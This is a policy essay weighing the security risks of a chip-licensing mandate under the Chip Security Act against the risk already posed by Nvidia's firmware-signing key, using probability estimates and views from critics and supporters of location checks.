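Nvidia already holds a key that could disable its chips. Whoever has this firmware-signing key can sign firmware that prevents a chip from starting or stops it on a chosen date. No government required the key, but it is the kind of single point of failure that Nvidia condemns in its post. The fair comparison is therefore between the risk with a mandate and the risk that chip owners already face.

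This reply to Nvidia has limits. Chip owners can protect themselves against malicious firmware by testing each update on a few machines first. They can't protect themselves this way against a licensing failure, because a licensed chip stops if no new license arrives. An attacker with the firmware-signing key also has to write working firmware and get it onto the machines, whereas an attacker who disables a licensing server only has to keep it disabled until the licenses run out.

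This table uses the formula to show how the risks add up. The annual chances are all assumptions, and each row includes everything in the rows above it.

| What could be compromised | Assumed annual chance | At least one compromise in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| The firmware-signing key, as today | 1% | 9.6% |
| A license-signing key as well | 1% | 18% |
| An online licensing server as well | 2% | 33% |
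| The same three, if the mandate makes the firmware-signing key a more attractive target | 2% for that key | 40% |

With these numbers, the existing key accounts for about a quarter of the final risk and the mandate for the rest. If the firmware-signing key already had a 5 percent annual chance of theft, owners would face a 40 percent risk over ten years without any mandate, and the license-signing key and server would raise it to 56 percent. The mandate would then add 16 percentage points, compared with 24 when the existing key is safer. The reply to Nvidia is therefore strongest if Nvidia protects its own key badly, but bad protection would not justify giving Nvidia more to protect.

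The table counts compromises but does not show how much damage each one does. Suppose a thief copies the license-signing key and unlocks 10,000 smuggled chips. Those chips would have worked anyway without a mandate, so the theft only removes a benefit of the scheme. A false shutdown of a hospital's chips, however, is a harm that might not have happened without the mandate. For chip owners, the added risk comes mainly from attacks that disable chips.

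Governments could still end up worse off after an undetected theft. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that verifying chips' locations would let the United States export more of them to trusted partners. If officials approved exporting a million extra chips because licenses seemed to control them, the theft of a license-signing key would leave more chips within smugglers' reach than if there had been no scheme.

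### What a licensing mandate would change

Customers already have to trust the chip maker, which controls the firmware-signing key. Under a licensing mandate, they would also have to trust a regulator's staff, computers and suppliers.

A mandate would also require a licensing service that runs continuously. A chip maker signs new firmware only occasionally and can postpone a release if it suspects an intruder. If a regulator shut down a licensing server to investigate, every chip's license would eventually expire, unless the regulator's staff had signed licenses offline in advance, as Petrie's firmware design allows.

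Under a licensing scheme, the chip maker would already have built and tested a function for stopping chips and distributed it in every one. Nvidia's present chips have no licensing check for an attacker to trigger, so malicious firmware would have to supply its own way of stopping the chip. The Viasat attackers likewise needed a destructive program as well as access to the network's management system.

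Finally, a mandate would give attackers a stronger motive. Someone who stole Nvidia's firmware-signing key today could use it to sabotage or spy on chips, but smugglers don't need it, because their chips already run. If chips needed licenses under the firmware design, someone with the same key could remove the licensing check and make billions of dollars' worth of smuggled chips usable. The mandate would therefore put Nvidia's existing key at greater risk, even if the regulator protected its own keys perfectly.

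Better security might offset some of this added risk. A law could require chip makers to keep firmware-signing keys in hardware security modules, divide them among several holders and allow outside audits. These rules would reduce an existing risk, but a government could impose them without requiring licenses.

### Critics and supporters of the Chip Security Act

The debate over the Chip Security Act often confuses location checks with licenses that can halt a chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a policy group that also opposes encryption backdoors, warns that the Act's security mechanism could give attackers a way to disable chips. It notes that American and allied governments use the same chips, so a flaw could also reveal the locations of sensitive systems. It also argues that attackers could use offline licensing, which the RAND report proposed, to make all American-made chips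 useless.

That last warning is overstated, since the Act's June 2026 text does not direct the Commerce Department to require such licenses, and a stolen license-signing key would not by itself stop a chip. The group also makes much the same mistake as Nvidia about Clipper's best-known flaw. Its concern about old chips is better founded, because owners may keep using chips for years after the manufacturer stops issuing fixes, and any flaw in a compulsory mechanism would remain.

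Supporters exaggerate too. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches, but the clause it quotes states only that the Act should not be read as requiring a kill switch.

The group's technical case is stronger. A software update could add a location check that estimates a chip's position to within about 50 miles. The check would use the same kind of authenticated channel that Nvidia already uses for attestation, and it would not read the owner's data or stop the chip. The group concludes that location checks would introduce no new hardware vulnerabilities. This is plausible, but the checks would still add software that responds to outside messages, and such software can have flaws. CSIS reports that critics fear a chip that "calls home" would give attackers a new opening for surveillance or sabotage.

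CSIS estimates that the checks would need 100 to 500 landmark servers, at a total cost of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. If each of 100 servers had a 1 percent annual chance of compromise, the operators would have a 63 percent chance of losing at least one that year. The chance is the same for ten license-signing keys over ten years, but the consequences of losing a landmark server would be much milder. An intruder on one server could falsify its measurements, but the operators could compare them with those from nearby servers.

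Location checks alone would therefore add much less risk than licenses. The Act's required study of stronger mechanisms could change that. To judge properly whether each mechanism would create new vulnerabilities, Commerce would need figures that chip makers have never published, such as how many people can use their firmware-signing keys and how many times those keys have been lost or exposed.
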